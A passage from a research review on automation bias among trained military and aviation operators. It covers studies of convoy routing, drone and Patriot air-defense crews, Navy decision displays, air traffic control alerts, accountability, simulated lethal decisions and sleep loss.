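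A smaller comparison let people reject both sources. Pearson, Welk and colleagues, in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, asked 126 undergraduates at North Carolina State University, with an average age of 19, to pick the safest of three routes for a military convoy through a hostile city. A map of enemy territory and past roadside bomb sites showed that one route was clearly the safest. An intelligence officer in a 30-second video recommended another. Neither source favored the third. The students chose the officer's route slightly more often than the map's, but the difference was not significant.

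*Leading the Convoy* compared these students with 29 members of special operations forces, average age 38, who were taking a course at a US Army base. A significantly larger share of the soldiers chose the third route. Fewer soldiers followed the map, but that difference could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.11), and the two groups followed the officer about equally often. The soldiers also rated the situation as less risky and less demanding.

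This independence would protect a crew against commission errors, but it can also produce worse decisions. According to the map's data, the third route was more dangerous than the one the map favored. The soldiers may have seen a tactical advantage that the map did not capture, or they may have trusted their own judgment too much. Nobody can tell which, because each person made only one choice and there was no known right answer. Pearson and colleagues noted that the map was not true automation, because it did not take over any part of the decision.

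These results fit poorly with the idea that military people are unusually obedient to machines. They also differ from the results of Klingbeil and colleagues' trust game, in which players followed the AI rather than the human expert. A soldier who has worked with ground controllers or intelligence officers makes the choice with experience that a player in an online game lacks.

### Whether trained operators notice how reliable the system is

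An operator with good judgment should rely less on a system that fails more often. The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory at Fort Rucker, Alabama, has tested whether serving personnel do this, and found only limited evidence that they do.

In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 Army aviators who averaged 2,188 flight hours. The aviators did four computer tasks at once: keeping a target centered, watching for system faults, answering radio messages and managing fuel-like resources. The setup resembled the flight task that Skitka and colleagues gave to undergraduates. The aviators could hand any task to the automation at any time, and the system also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped. The automation was about 90% reliable in two of the four trials and about 70% reliable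 in the other two.

The aviators used the automation about equally in both conditions, although it failed roughly three times as often in one as in the other. Ranes and colleagues suggested that the aviators may have considered both failure rates acceptable. This made some sense, because aviators scored about one point higher for every additional 10% of the time they left the automation on. But each trial lasted only five minutes, so they may not have noticed the difference in failure rates. The sample was also too small to rule out a moderate effect of failure rate on use.

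The aviators' answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used the automation, but the busier they felt, the more likely they were to accept a prompt to switch it on. This is roughly what the attention account predicts, though accepting help when busy is also reasonable. The analysis measured how long the automation stayed on, not how many failures the aviators caught.

Neither flight hours nor age predicted how well the aviators did. Evidence from 17 people is weak, but it suggests a problem with recruiting experts for abstract laboratory tasks. If the task does not draw on what pilots know, we may learn little more about flying by testing pilots than by testing students.

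An earlier experiment at the same laboratory used more realistic equipment. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues put 22 qualified Army drone operators through a 60-minute mission in the Army's own simulator. Their main job was to search a busy civilian area for a high-value person. Meanwhile, a new target identification system reported armored vehicles at map positions, and the operators had to check each position with the drone's camera and confirm or deny the report. The system was 90% accurate for 11 operators and 70% accurate for the other 11, and the rest of its alerts were false.

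The two groups gave similar answers on both main trust questionnaires. The researchers had planned for a large difference and observed a very small one. On individual questions, though, operators with the more accurate system rated it as more consistent and were more willing to believe it over themselves when uncertain. The gap in trust was widest among the most tired operators, who had all come to the laboratory after a duty day of more than 12 hours. But dividing 22 people by both accuracy and fatigue leaves very few in each group, so the fatigue result needs to be repeated.

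Wilson and colleagues wanted a reliable way to change operators' trust for later research, and they concluded that the method they tested did not work without modification. Their results cover what operators said about the system. The experiment could have produced much more useful evidence on automation bias, because each false alert gave an operator the chance to confirm a vehicle that was not there. Counting these false confirmations at each level of accuracy would give something close to a commission error rate for trained military operators.

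Fighter pilots did better at judging individual systems in an experiment by Lyons and colleagues at the US Air Force and two contractors. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) reports that 13 active and retired pilots flew six scenarios in a highly realistic cockpit simulator. In each scenario, a pilot watched four drones for errors, reported unusual behavior and chose one drone to strike a ground target. A drone malfunctioned in four of the scenarios.

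Earlier laboratory studies found a "pull-down effect", in which one faulty device lowers people's trust in the others. The pilots trusted the faulty drone less, but their trust in the other drones did not drop significantly. They also reported a higher workload with the faulty drone, perhaps because they were watching it more closely.

Lyons told Dolan that researchers should test their theories in realistic settings with people other than students wherever they can. He also warned against relying on a single study with a small sample. With 13 pilots, an effect has to be large to reach significance, so the lack of a significant effect does not show that pilots are immune to automation bias. No students flew the same scenarios, so the difference from earlier studies could come from the simulator or the task. The pilots were also assigned to look for errors, a reminder that a crew whose software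 has worked for months does not have.

### Skill and checking

A simple model separates failing to look at the evidence against a label from failing to recognize what it shows. Let *v* be the chance that the operator examines the independent evidence, and *r* the chance that someone who examines it will see that the label is wrong. Suppose also that an operator who sees the conflict always rejects the label, and that one who does not see it always follows. The chance of following a wrong label is then

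$$1 - v \cdot r$$

Task skill raises *r*. If operators always look (*v* = 1), raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the error rate from 50% to 10%. If they look only one time in five (*v* = 0.2), the same improvement cuts it only from 90% to 82%. These numbers are invented, but they show why expertise may help a lot in one experiment and very little in another.

In the aircraft-identification test, *v* was close to 1 because participants had to classify the aircraft before they saw the advice. Anyone who then switched had already looked at the picture, so the test could detect the strong form of automation bias but not the weak form, in which people never look. It also could not detect omission errors, because nobody had the chance to act on a problem that the AI had failed to flag. A Patriot operator, by contrast, sees the track and its label together and can accept the label without examining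 the track's speed or route.

The undergraduates in the original flight experiment could read the instruments well, as their low error rate without the aid showed, so more skill could hardly have helped them. This makes them better stand-ins for trained operators than the civilians in the aircraft test, at least for studying whether an aid makes people look at the instruments less.

The little evidence on checking by experts does not suggest that experience solves the problem. Experienced airline pilots did worse than inexperienced ones in the 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, and the pilots who shut down the wrong engine in 1992 knew how to read engine instruments. Both results are reasons to doubt that expertise alone would make military operators look more often, though neither shows that they would behave as the pilots did.

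The best-supported conclusion is that expertise improves task skill and sometimes makes people more willing to reject a source. Studies that test civilians on a military task they cannot do will therefore overstate how often trained operators follow wrong advice. Few studies have tested whether expertise also makes operators check advice more often. Researchers could test this by training civilians until they identified aircraft as accurately as serving operators, then showing both groups each aircraft's picture and label together and recording which features they examined. If the operators still made fewer errors because they checked more often, military training would have increased checking more than practice at the task had.

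## Whether the simulated task resembles the real one

An operator who doubts a label needs something to check it against. The students in Skitka and colleagues' experiment had gauges that were always right, and the West Point cadets had a picture of the aircraft. A Patriot crew has a symbol, a few numbers and perhaps a voice from headquarters, and much of this comes from the same radar and software as the label. An experiment that makes labels easier to check than they are in combat may mispredict what crews do, even if it tests real operators.

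### Physical and psychological fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulation matches the real task. Physical fidelity is the match in equipment, such as consoles, switches and displays, and psychological fidelity is the match in the thinking that the task demands. An experiment with a trained crew in a working Patriot shelter would have high physical fidelity but could still have low psychological fidelity. If the software mislabeled a track every five minutes, for example, the crew would soon learn to doubt every label, whereas serious failures in service are rare. The drone operators in Wilson and colleagues' study used the Army's own simulator, but they had orders to check every reported vehicle, so they had little chance to become complacent.

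The task features that matter most for automation bias are whether the operator can verify the output, how independent the other evidence is, how heavy the workload is, how much time the operator has, and how clear the right answer is.

Independence limits what even a skilled operator can do. In the model of skill and checking above, *r* was the chance that someone who examines the evidence will see that a label is wrong. Let *s* be the chance that whatever misled the software has also corrupted the other evidence. Then

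$$r \le 1 - s$$

In the flight experiment *s* was zero, because the gauges never failed. It can be much higher in air defense. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* (Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan) describes how Patriot batteries close to each other can create false targets on each other's screens. The displayed speed and altitude are also those of the false target, so they may fit the label. An IFF query gets no reply, as would also happen with a hostile missile. Only a source outside the battery, such as another radar, is likely to expose the mistake. IFF can also fail by itself, and it was working poorly aboard the cruiser USS Gettysburg when the ship shot down an American fighter in 2024.

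Time and workload determine whether the crew can check the computer against another source. According to Cummings and colleagues, operators have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision in Patriot's automatic mode, too little time to identify a false target or check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly. The students had only ten seconds to respond to a gauge, but reading a gauge is much faster than calling headquarters. Workload may also impair performance only above a threshold that a simple simulation never reaches. In an experiment on supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, operators did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12.

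### Recommendations and raw information

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) studied a task closer to a military problem than the one in the flight experiment. Eighteen participants chose which enemy unit to attack and which friendly unit should attack it, while also doing a second task. They worked sometimes without help and sometimes with one of four kinds of automation. One kind only organized the relevant information, and the other three also advised on the choice. The automation was right in 80% of trials in one condition and 60% in the other.

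When the automation was right, participants decided faster than they did unaided. When the more reliable automation was wrong, their accuracy fell further with advice than with organized information alone. With the less reliable automation, errors in either the advice or the organized information reduced accuracy. Rovira and colleagues concluded that designers who cannot guarantee reliable advice should give users organized information or tools for inspecting the raw data.

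The experiment used a task with targets and weapons, and its results support the direction of the laboratory effect. They also suggest that the form of the aid matters, since the same people did worse with wrong advice than with wrong information. But each trial had a definite best answer that the researchers could score, and even the better automation failed once in every five trials, which a Patriot crew would not tolerate for long. Eighteen people are also too few to estimate the size of the effect well.

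A Patriot label falls somewhere between information and advice. "Cruise missile" is information, but it is also a conclusion the software has drawn from radar data. Where crews may fire on classification alone, the label is almost a recommendation to fire. In those cases, Rovira and colleagues' results on advice are probably the better guide.

### Shoot-or-not decisions with AI labels

In August and September 2024, researchers at UNSW Canberra tested software labels on 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, in two rounds with different participants (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Each trainee played a gunner protecting soldiers on reconnaissance and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a person appeared and eventually produced an object: a rifle or a camera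 in one series, and a gun or a phone in the other. The trainee moved a crosshair with a mouse and could shoot or let the clip run out. The correct decision was to shoot if the person was armed and hold fire otherwise.

A third of the clips had a correct label imitating the output of vision AI (software that detects and labels objects in video), a third had an incorrect one, and a third had none. The labels made no significant difference. The researchers suspected that the first round's video was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it for the second round, but the result was the same.

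| | Clear video (54 trainees) | Blurred video (27 trainees) |
|---|---|---|
| All clips | 77.6% correct | 69.4% correct |
| Correct label | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| No label | 78.2% | 66.7% |
| Incorrect label | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes the figures for each kind of label to the series with the camera, but they average to the accuracy for both series together.)

This is weaker evidence against automation bias than it may seem. The first round had about 216 decisions with each kind of label, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the gain from a correct label over an incorrect one runs from −5 to +11 percentage points. The second round had half as many decisions, and its interval runs from −15 to +10 points. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice in about 8% of the trials where they received it, and both intervals include an effect of that size.

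The trainees also had good reason to ignore the labels, which were wrong as often as they were right. If a trainee saw four correct and four incorrect labels in random order, there was a nearly 80% chance that at least one of the first two was incorrect. Many said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use a more realistic reliability, such as 80%. They also note that the clips lacked urgency and the threats were obvious.

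The trainees made many mistakes when they trusted their own eyes. The camera had an unusual shape, and many trainees took it for a weapon. For a person in military clothing with an incorrect label, the researchers' statistical model predicted a 94% chance of a correct decision when the person held a rifle, but only 32% when the person held the camera. Correct labels could have prevented many of these mistakes, yet they did not noticeably improve accuracy in that series. Trainees remained highly confident even when they were wrong.

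The paper says trainees hesitated to shoot, citing 96% accuracy in clips where they should have held fire and 69% in clips where they should have fired. Those rates would produce the overall accuracy of 77.6% only if about two-thirds of the clips showed an armed person, but the study was designed to have half. The numbers add up if 96% is the accuracy of decisions to hold fire and 69% the accuracy of decisions to shoot. On that reading, trainees fired in about 68% of trials, and nearly a third of their shots were at someone unarmed. This would mean that they shot too readily, and that the labels didn't cause or correct the problem.

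### When the crew sees only processed tracks

The Canberra trainees could compare a label with the object in a person's hands. They would have judged the video separately from the software, so either could be right when the other was wrong. A Patriot crew has no picture of the aircraft and cannot form an impression of it without the software.

Labels therefore probably influence an air-defense crew's decisions much more than they influenced the trainees'. The trainees' own answers are weak evidence for this. When the video was blurred, they reported a positive effect from correct labels in 38% of cases, up from 29%, and a negative effect from incorrect labels in 45%, up from 34%. But their decisions showed no such change.

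A label can influence a crew more without making it more biased, because a crew with no other information does best to follow a label that is usually right. Cummings and colleagues quote the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command, which described soldiers in 2003 as "100% reliant on Patriot weapon system". Those soldiers may have been complacent, or the Army may have given them no practical alternative.

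A useful experiment would put evidence that contradicts the software outside the display and make it take time to obtain. For instance, a crew could learn that a track was friendly by making a ten-second call to headquarters while other tracks approached. The researchers could vary the length of the call and the reliability of the software, and measure how often crews called. If crews stopped calling even when they had time to spare, that would be much better evidence of complacency than a mistaken launch.

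Giving crews more raw data, as Rovira and colleagues' recommendation might suggest, can overload them. Cummings and colleagues describe preliminary work in which military personnel matched missiles to missions using two displays. A detailed display gave them too much work, while a graphical one with more automation did not give them enough detail to understand the problem fully.

### Experienced Navy teams and a display of evidence

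Few researchers have studied experienced air-defense teams in a simulator that reproduces this uncertainty. The US Navy did so in its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) program, which it started after the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) reports tests of a display for a warship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who together decide how to respond to approaching aircraft.

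In earlier tests with the Navy's existing displays, experienced officers made errors that can occur without bad advice from a machine. They mixed up similar track numbers, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, and kept their first view of a threat regardless of new information. Such errors make automation bias harder to study in realistic settings, because a team that misidentifies an aircraft may have trusted a wrong label or may have attached the right information to the wrong track.

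The designers decided that the new display should not filter the data heavily or make decisions for the officers. One panel plotted a track's past altitude and distance so that the officers didn't have to remember them. Another listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of a track, the missing information, and the assumptions the assessment required. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might require assuming that it carried a weapon, and the officers could check this by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

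Eight expert teams each ran two scenarios with the new display added to their usual equipment and two without it, in an order that varied between teams. The scenarios presented many tracks in a short time, and a significant number were highly ambiguous. With the display, the teams talked significantly less to clarify what was happening, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the display 66% of the time.

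Each team was compared with itself, so differences in skill between teams cannot explain the improvement. The test is good evidence that a display can help experienced teams with a realistic problem. But none of these measures counts how often a team accepted a wrong assessment, so the test does not show how those teams would have handled one that the software presented with high confidence.

The version the teams tested had a panel of colored squares showing how closely a track matched the profile of a known threat. This panel was closer to a verdict than a list of evidence is. Morrison and colleagues dropped it because the officers disliked it and did not use it as intended. The officers may have preferred evidence to a verdict, although they may have just found the panel confusing.

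The program also showed that a modest simulator can pose a hard, relevant problem. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, described plans for a later experiment with six-person teams in 30-minute Persian Gulf scenarios. The simulator ran on personal computers and did not exchange data with the new display, so role players had to smooth over any discrepancies between the two. Yet the scenarios contained a real dilemma, because the rules told a team to verify that an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it, and by then the aircraft could already be close enough to fire at the ship.

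Johnston and colleagues had trouble getting expert observers to agree on how to score teams' actions in such scenarios, so they redesigned the scoring form and retrained the observers. Laboratory tasks with one right answer avoid this problem, but they leave out situations in which a careful crew and a complacent one might make the same decision for different reasons.

### A check against air traffic control records

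Unlike air defense, air traffic control has a large record of how trained people respond to imperfect automation at work. Radar software gives controllers a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Many of these alerts are false, and laboratory research suggests that people who hear too many false alarms start to ignore true ones (the "cry-wolf" effect). In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, for example, student pilots complied less with traffic alerts as false ones became more common. Ignoring a true alert is closer to algorithm aversion than to automation bias, but comparing controllers' responses with the laboratory results still tests whether a finding about imperfect automation holds in the field.

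Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records of 497 alerts at five facilities. They established whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how long the response took. False alerts made up 47% of the total. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more true ones or respond to them more slowly, and aircraft there did not come too close to each other more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

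The study compared only five facilities, so it could have missed a moderate effect. False alerts might also have been common enough at every facility to make all controllers slightly less responsive, which a comparison between facilities would not reveal. Even so, the early responses make it unlikely that controllers were waiting for the software to alert them to conflicts.

Two studies of air traffic control show why a count of unanswered alerts can mislead. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined. Many alerts were very brief, and a controller who has already turned an aircraft has no reason to respond again, so a missing response does not necessarily mean neglect. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai,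 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route airspace were nuisances. That estimate was based partly on how often controllers responded, so it cannot be used to judge whether they were right to ignore those alerts.

Expertise alone does not explain why the field results differ from the laboratory's. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) found that professional controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with reliable automation, but did significantly worse when it was imperfect. They tended to do worse when the automation missed conflicts than when it gave false alarms, though the difference was marginal. The field records concern false alarms, so they may have captured the less harmful kind of failure.

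The controllers' everyday task is a more likely explanation. Planning how to keep aircraft apart is central to their job, and the alert is a backup. They can judge an alert without relying on the software that produced it, because they have flight plans, can see where each aircraft is heading, and can talk to the pilots. Some also have other automated tools. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of West African airspace, describes controllers using separate warnings about flight plans, routes and altitudes to anticipate conflicts. The right answer is also fairly clear, because the rules specify how far apart aircraft must stay.

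A Patriot crew has few of these advantages. Its software does most of the finding and classifying of tracks, it usually cannot ask an unknown pilot to identify himself, and hostile intent is much harder to establish than distance. The controllers' records are therefore good evidence that people can work with unreliable alerts without neglecting them when they keep their own picture of the situation, but weak evidence that a crew can do so when its picture comes from the same software it is supposed to check.

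## Whether danger and accountability change behavior

The students in the original flight experiment were safe, could not hurt anyone and never had to explain a wrong answer. A Patriot crew may be under attack, may kill an allied pilot, and may have to justify its decision to investigators afterwards. In some experiments, participants who expected to justify their decisions made fewer errors with automation, but in others accountability made no difference. Danger and killing are much harder to study because experimenters cannot put participants in mortal danger or let them kill anyone. The nearest evidence comes from simulated killing, doctors at work, people who had gone a night without sleep, and a senior air defender's account of soldiers under attack.

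### Why the pressures can conflict

A crew that fears an incoming missile has a reason to fire, and a crew that fears killing a friendly pilot has a reason to wait. Suppose the crew puts the chance that a track is hostile at *q*. Let *M* be the harm if it lets a missile through, and *F* the harm if it shoots down a friendly aircraft. Waiting then costs *qM* on average and firing costs (1 − *q*)*F*, so the crew does better to fire when

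$$q > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a crew considers a missile strike and friendly fire equally bad, it should fire once it thinks the track is more likely hostile than not. The required probability falls to 25% if the crew considers a missile strike three times as bad, and rises to 75% if it considers friendly fire three times as bad. Suppose the software labels a friendly aircraft as a missile. A crew that needs 75% but is only 60% sure of the label will wait and avoid a commission error, even if it looked at no more evidence than a crew that would have fired. A lower error rate under higher stakes therefore does not prove that people are checking more.

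The same quantities show how each fear changes the value of a check. If a crew is about to fire, a check that settles whether the track is hostile is worth (1 − *q*)*F*, because it removes the risk of friendly fire. This value doesn't depend on the harm a missile could do, so a crew that becomes more afraid of the missile has no more reason to check a hostile label, and it has more to lose from the delay. If the crew is about to wait, the check is worth *qM*, so greater fear of the missile gives it more reason to examine tracks that the software has ranked as unimportant.

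In this model, danger should reduce only omission errors, and fear of friendly fire should reduce only commission errors. Frightened people may not weigh harms this neatly, but high stakes probably do not have a uniform effect.

Accountability pushes operators to avoid whichever mistake their superiors are likely to blame them for. Crews have a personal reason to wait if they expect an investigation like the one after the Gettysburg shootdown, and a reason to fire if their commander blames them for every missile that gets through. Accountability can also lead operators to defer to the software, because following an approved system is easier to defend than overruling it. The Canadian judges and lawyers described earlier preferred risk-assessment software partly for this reason.

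### Experiments on accountability

Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested whether accountability reduces the bias in two groups of participants in a simulated cockpit. Those who saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias. According to Kupfer and colleagues (2023) in *Check the box!*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in a flight simulation in 2000 that accountability for overall performance or for accurate decisions could reduce the bias. What people are accountable for probably matters, because a crew accountable mainly for its reaction time has little reason to spend time on checks.

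Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, used a task closer to air defense, in which 52 undergraduates did simulated combat identification with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the researchers held accountable. The accountable students may have paid more attention to evidence that the aid was unreliable. An aid that fails this often gives people plenty of that evidence within one session, whereas a Patriot crew rarely sees any.

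Wilkins (2019) pointed out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis at Arizona State University, that the researcher in the earlier experiments also posed as an authority figure and stayed nearby. To remove this influence, Wilkins had 40 people play a hospital scheduling game alongside a computer agent. Half read in their training slides that an expert would interview them afterwards about their strategies. The other half heard that nobody was collecting data because a hard drive had broken.

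The players who expected an interview gave the agent an average of 13.9 doctors, nurses and surgeons, against 9.25 for the other players. As a result, the agent treated more patients and the players treated fewer, and the combined scores did not differ significantly (137.6 against 135.8). The agent gave no advice, so the game could not measure automation bias. But the result suggests that accountability can shift effort between parts of a job without improving overall performance. A crew that expects questions about friendly fire might check unknown aircraft more carefully and watch for missiles less.

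Accountability may also make people less confident without making them more accurate. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) ran two experiments without automation in which participants had to justify their judgments on randomly selected trials. Participants were less confident on those trials but no more accurate, and they reached their judgments in the same way. A demand for justification that varies from trial to trial may be too weak to change how people think.

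Kupfer and colleagues tested the effect of simply telling people that they were responsible for a decision. Participants chose among job applicants using an AI-based dashboard. Some received only general information about the system, some were also told that it could make errors, and some were told that they were responsible for the decision. Participants told about errors checked the system's output more than the others did, but telling participants that they were responsible did not increase checking. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants.

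A warning about errors gives people something to look for, while a reminder of responsibility may only confirm what they already assume. But a warning does not solve the problem, since the students in the original flight experiment knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong advice. Another possible reason for the result is that the reminder did not lead anyone to expect questions. Wilkins distinguishes responsibility, an obligation set in advance, from accountability, a readiness to explain one's actions to someone else, so a person can accept responsibility without preparing to explain their actions.

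The effect of accountability also depends on the audience. A 1999 review by the psychologists Lerner and Tetlock, which Wilkins summarizes, found that accountability usually helped most when people knew about it before they decided and did not know their audience. A Patriot crew knows beforehand that it may have to explain a launch, but it also knows its superiors. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, people who expected to justify their views to someone who disagreed either thought about them in a more complex way or changed them. A crew whose commander trusts the software might change its view and accept the software's label.

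Automation may also weaken operators' sense of accountability. Cummings warned in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that accountability could erode if a computer system diminishes its users' sense of moral agency and responsibility. This is a particular concern in Patriot's automatic mode, where an operator can let the system fire without pressing a button. Crew members can also leave the responsibility to one another.

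### Airline pilots who felt accountable

The 1998 simulator experiment in which experienced airline pilots were more prone to omission errors also tested accountability. Its scenarios allowed both omission and commission errors. The accountability the researchers imposed had no significant effect on performance. They then reanalyzed their data, comparing pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors.

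This second result is only a correlation, because the researchers could not randomly assign pilots to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without the feeling causing the checks. Checking thoroughly may also have made pilots feel more accountable. The self-reports were not fully reliable either, since pilots describing their decisions often "remembered" cues that had never appeared. The researchers also chose this comparison after the planned one had failed, which makes the result more likely to reflect chance. Burdick and colleagues' result has some of the same weaknesses, because it also depends on whether participants saw themselves as accountable.

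Holding pilots accountable to an experimenter did not reduce their errors, and this may be the more useful finding for air defense. Airline pilots already answer to their employers and to regulators, so an experimenter's questions may have added little. Undergraduates in a laboratory start with almost no accountability, so adding some could help them more. If this is right, professionals make these errors less often than unaccountable students do, and an army would gain less from threatening its crews with more investigations than experiments that hold students accountable suggest. But the pilots still made errors despite the accountability they already had.

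### Simulated decisions to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to decide whether a drone should fire a missile. Participants first saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction from a drone strike. They also learned that civilians would die if they let enemies go, so they could not avoid responsibility for deaths by refusing to fire.

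In each of 12 trials, the researchers flashed eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried a symbol for enemies and four a symbol for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed with the answer half the time and disagreed half the time, regardless of whether the answer was right. The participant then answered again, in most versions heard or read the robot's opinion of the new answer, and decided whether to fire. Participants never learned whether any decision had been correct.

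The first experiment used 135 undergraduates and a life-size humanoid robot, either physically present or projected on a screen. The second used 423 American adults online, with three virtual robots that differed in how human they seemed.

| | Undergraduates (135) | Online adults (423) |
|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
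| Went against first identification when deciding whether to fire, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identification correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98% of the time. Its appearance made little difference, with online participants changing their identification in 65% to 69% of disagreements across the designs. Undergraduates who changed their answer when the robot disagreed had been less confident at first than those who kept it (49% compared with 66%). Online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves.

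These reversal rates are not commission error rates, because the robot was sometimes right. If the undergraduates' first answers were as accurate in the trials with disagreement as they were overall, the published averages imply that they gave up a correct answer about 53% of the time and a wrong one about 72% of the time. (The same calculation for the online group would have people giving up correct answers more readily than wrong ones, which contradicts the researchers' own analysis. The online group's accuracy in those trials must have differed from its average.)

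The 53% rate in the drone task is far above the 18% at which young civilians followed wrong AI advice in the aircraft-identification test, but the difference does not show that lethal decisions make people more deferential. Participants in the aircraft test could look at the picture again, while those in the drone task had only their memory of a symbol and were, on average, only about 55% confident in their first answers. If they thought the robot was better at the task, following it was reasonable. Like a Patriot crew with no source outside its own display, they had no contrary evidence to go back to, so many of their reversals would not count as automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' narrow definition.

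Every participant in both experiments made decisions about killing, and no group did the same task with nothing at stake, so it is unclear whether the thought of dead children increased deference, reduced it or had no effect. The best clue is that participants were less willing to change a first judgment from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues interpreted this as reluctance to kill, and suggested that people might resist bad advice to harm someone more than bad advice to hold back.

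That would count against one explanation Skitka considered for commission errors, that people generally prefer doing something to doing nothing. But the Australian trainees who played a gunner protecting soldiers seem to have erred the other way and shot too readily, so even the direction of the effect may depend on the story participants hear.

A simulated killing can show how people decide when they imagine victims and try to avoid harming them, but it cannot reproduce the fear of dying or the knowledge that a mistake is permanent. Participants in the drone task could also take as long as they liked to make each identification. They said they took the task seriously, but the researchers had excluded online participants who said otherwise. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledged that the task was not particularly stressful and did not resemble real military procedures, and called for tests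 with military personnel.

### Professionals at work and in the laboratory

*The "laboratory" effect* (Gur et al., 2008) compared the same professionals with and without real consequences. Nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in a laboratory, including some that each had originally read in the clinic, where their decision had determined whether a woman came back for further tests. On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (*p* = 0.035), and they differed less from one another there.

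If real consequences explain this, laboratory studies may make trained operators look worse than they are at work. But a clinic differs from a laboratory in other ways. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) noted in *Screening Mammography* that in two earlier studies where readers did better in the clinic, they had computer-aided diagnosis or additional images there that the test lacked.

Soh and colleagues therefore gave ten expert readers in Australia the same information in the test as in the clinic, except in one condition that left out a woman's earlier mammograms. The readers' test decisions agreed with their clinical ones at 0.72 to 0.73 with the earlier mammograms and 0.69 without them, where 1 is perfect agreement. Five other readers who read one set twice under identical conditions agreed with themselves at 0.77. Real consequences seem to have changed the decisions very little once the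 information was the same.

The readers also did at least as well in the test as in the clinic, but the choice of cases may explain this. The researchers aimed to give each reader ten cancers he or she had caught in the clinic and ten he or she had missed. On a second reading, he or she would probably catch some of the missed cancers, whatever the stakes.

Both studies concern overall skill rather than automation bias, because neither compared readers with and without an automated aid. They suggest that an experimenter who wants professionals to behave as they do at work should first give them the information they have there. For a Patriot crew, this would include the flight plans and the voice link to headquarters.

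### Checking after a night without sleep

Crews under repeated attack are likely to lose sleep. Researchers in Berlin reported in 2011 that people checked an automated aid's diagnoses more when they were tired. The researchers had 32 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system while the aid diagnosed its faults. To verify a diagnosis, the students had to click on instruments, which then showed their readings for ten seconds. Each student worked one session during the day and another from four to eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake.

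The researchers had trained the students to diagnose faults themselves and had warned them to check the aid. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis late in the second session. Seven of the 16 students who met this error during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who met it at night. At night, the students also looked at more of the relevant readings (97% against 92%) and spent longer before ordering a repair (22.7 seconds against 19.6).

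The researchers suggested that the students knew they were impaired and worked harder to compensate. At night the students rated their workload as higher and responded more slowly to a secondary task. Those whose aid also carried out repairs had more trouble at night when they had to go back to working without it. An air-defense crew that compensated in the same way might examine one track carefully but be slow to get to another.

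The experiment is a good reason to doubt that strain always makes automation bias worse, but its error rates rest on only eight errors, and the students' task left them time to check. Being tired is also different from being afraid. Ferguson, in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, describes work at Washington State University suggesting that sleep-deprived people have difficulty adapting to the unexpected. Both results could hold for the same crew if a tired operator carefully follows a familiar checking procedure but is slow to notice that it no longer works.

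### An account of crews under attack

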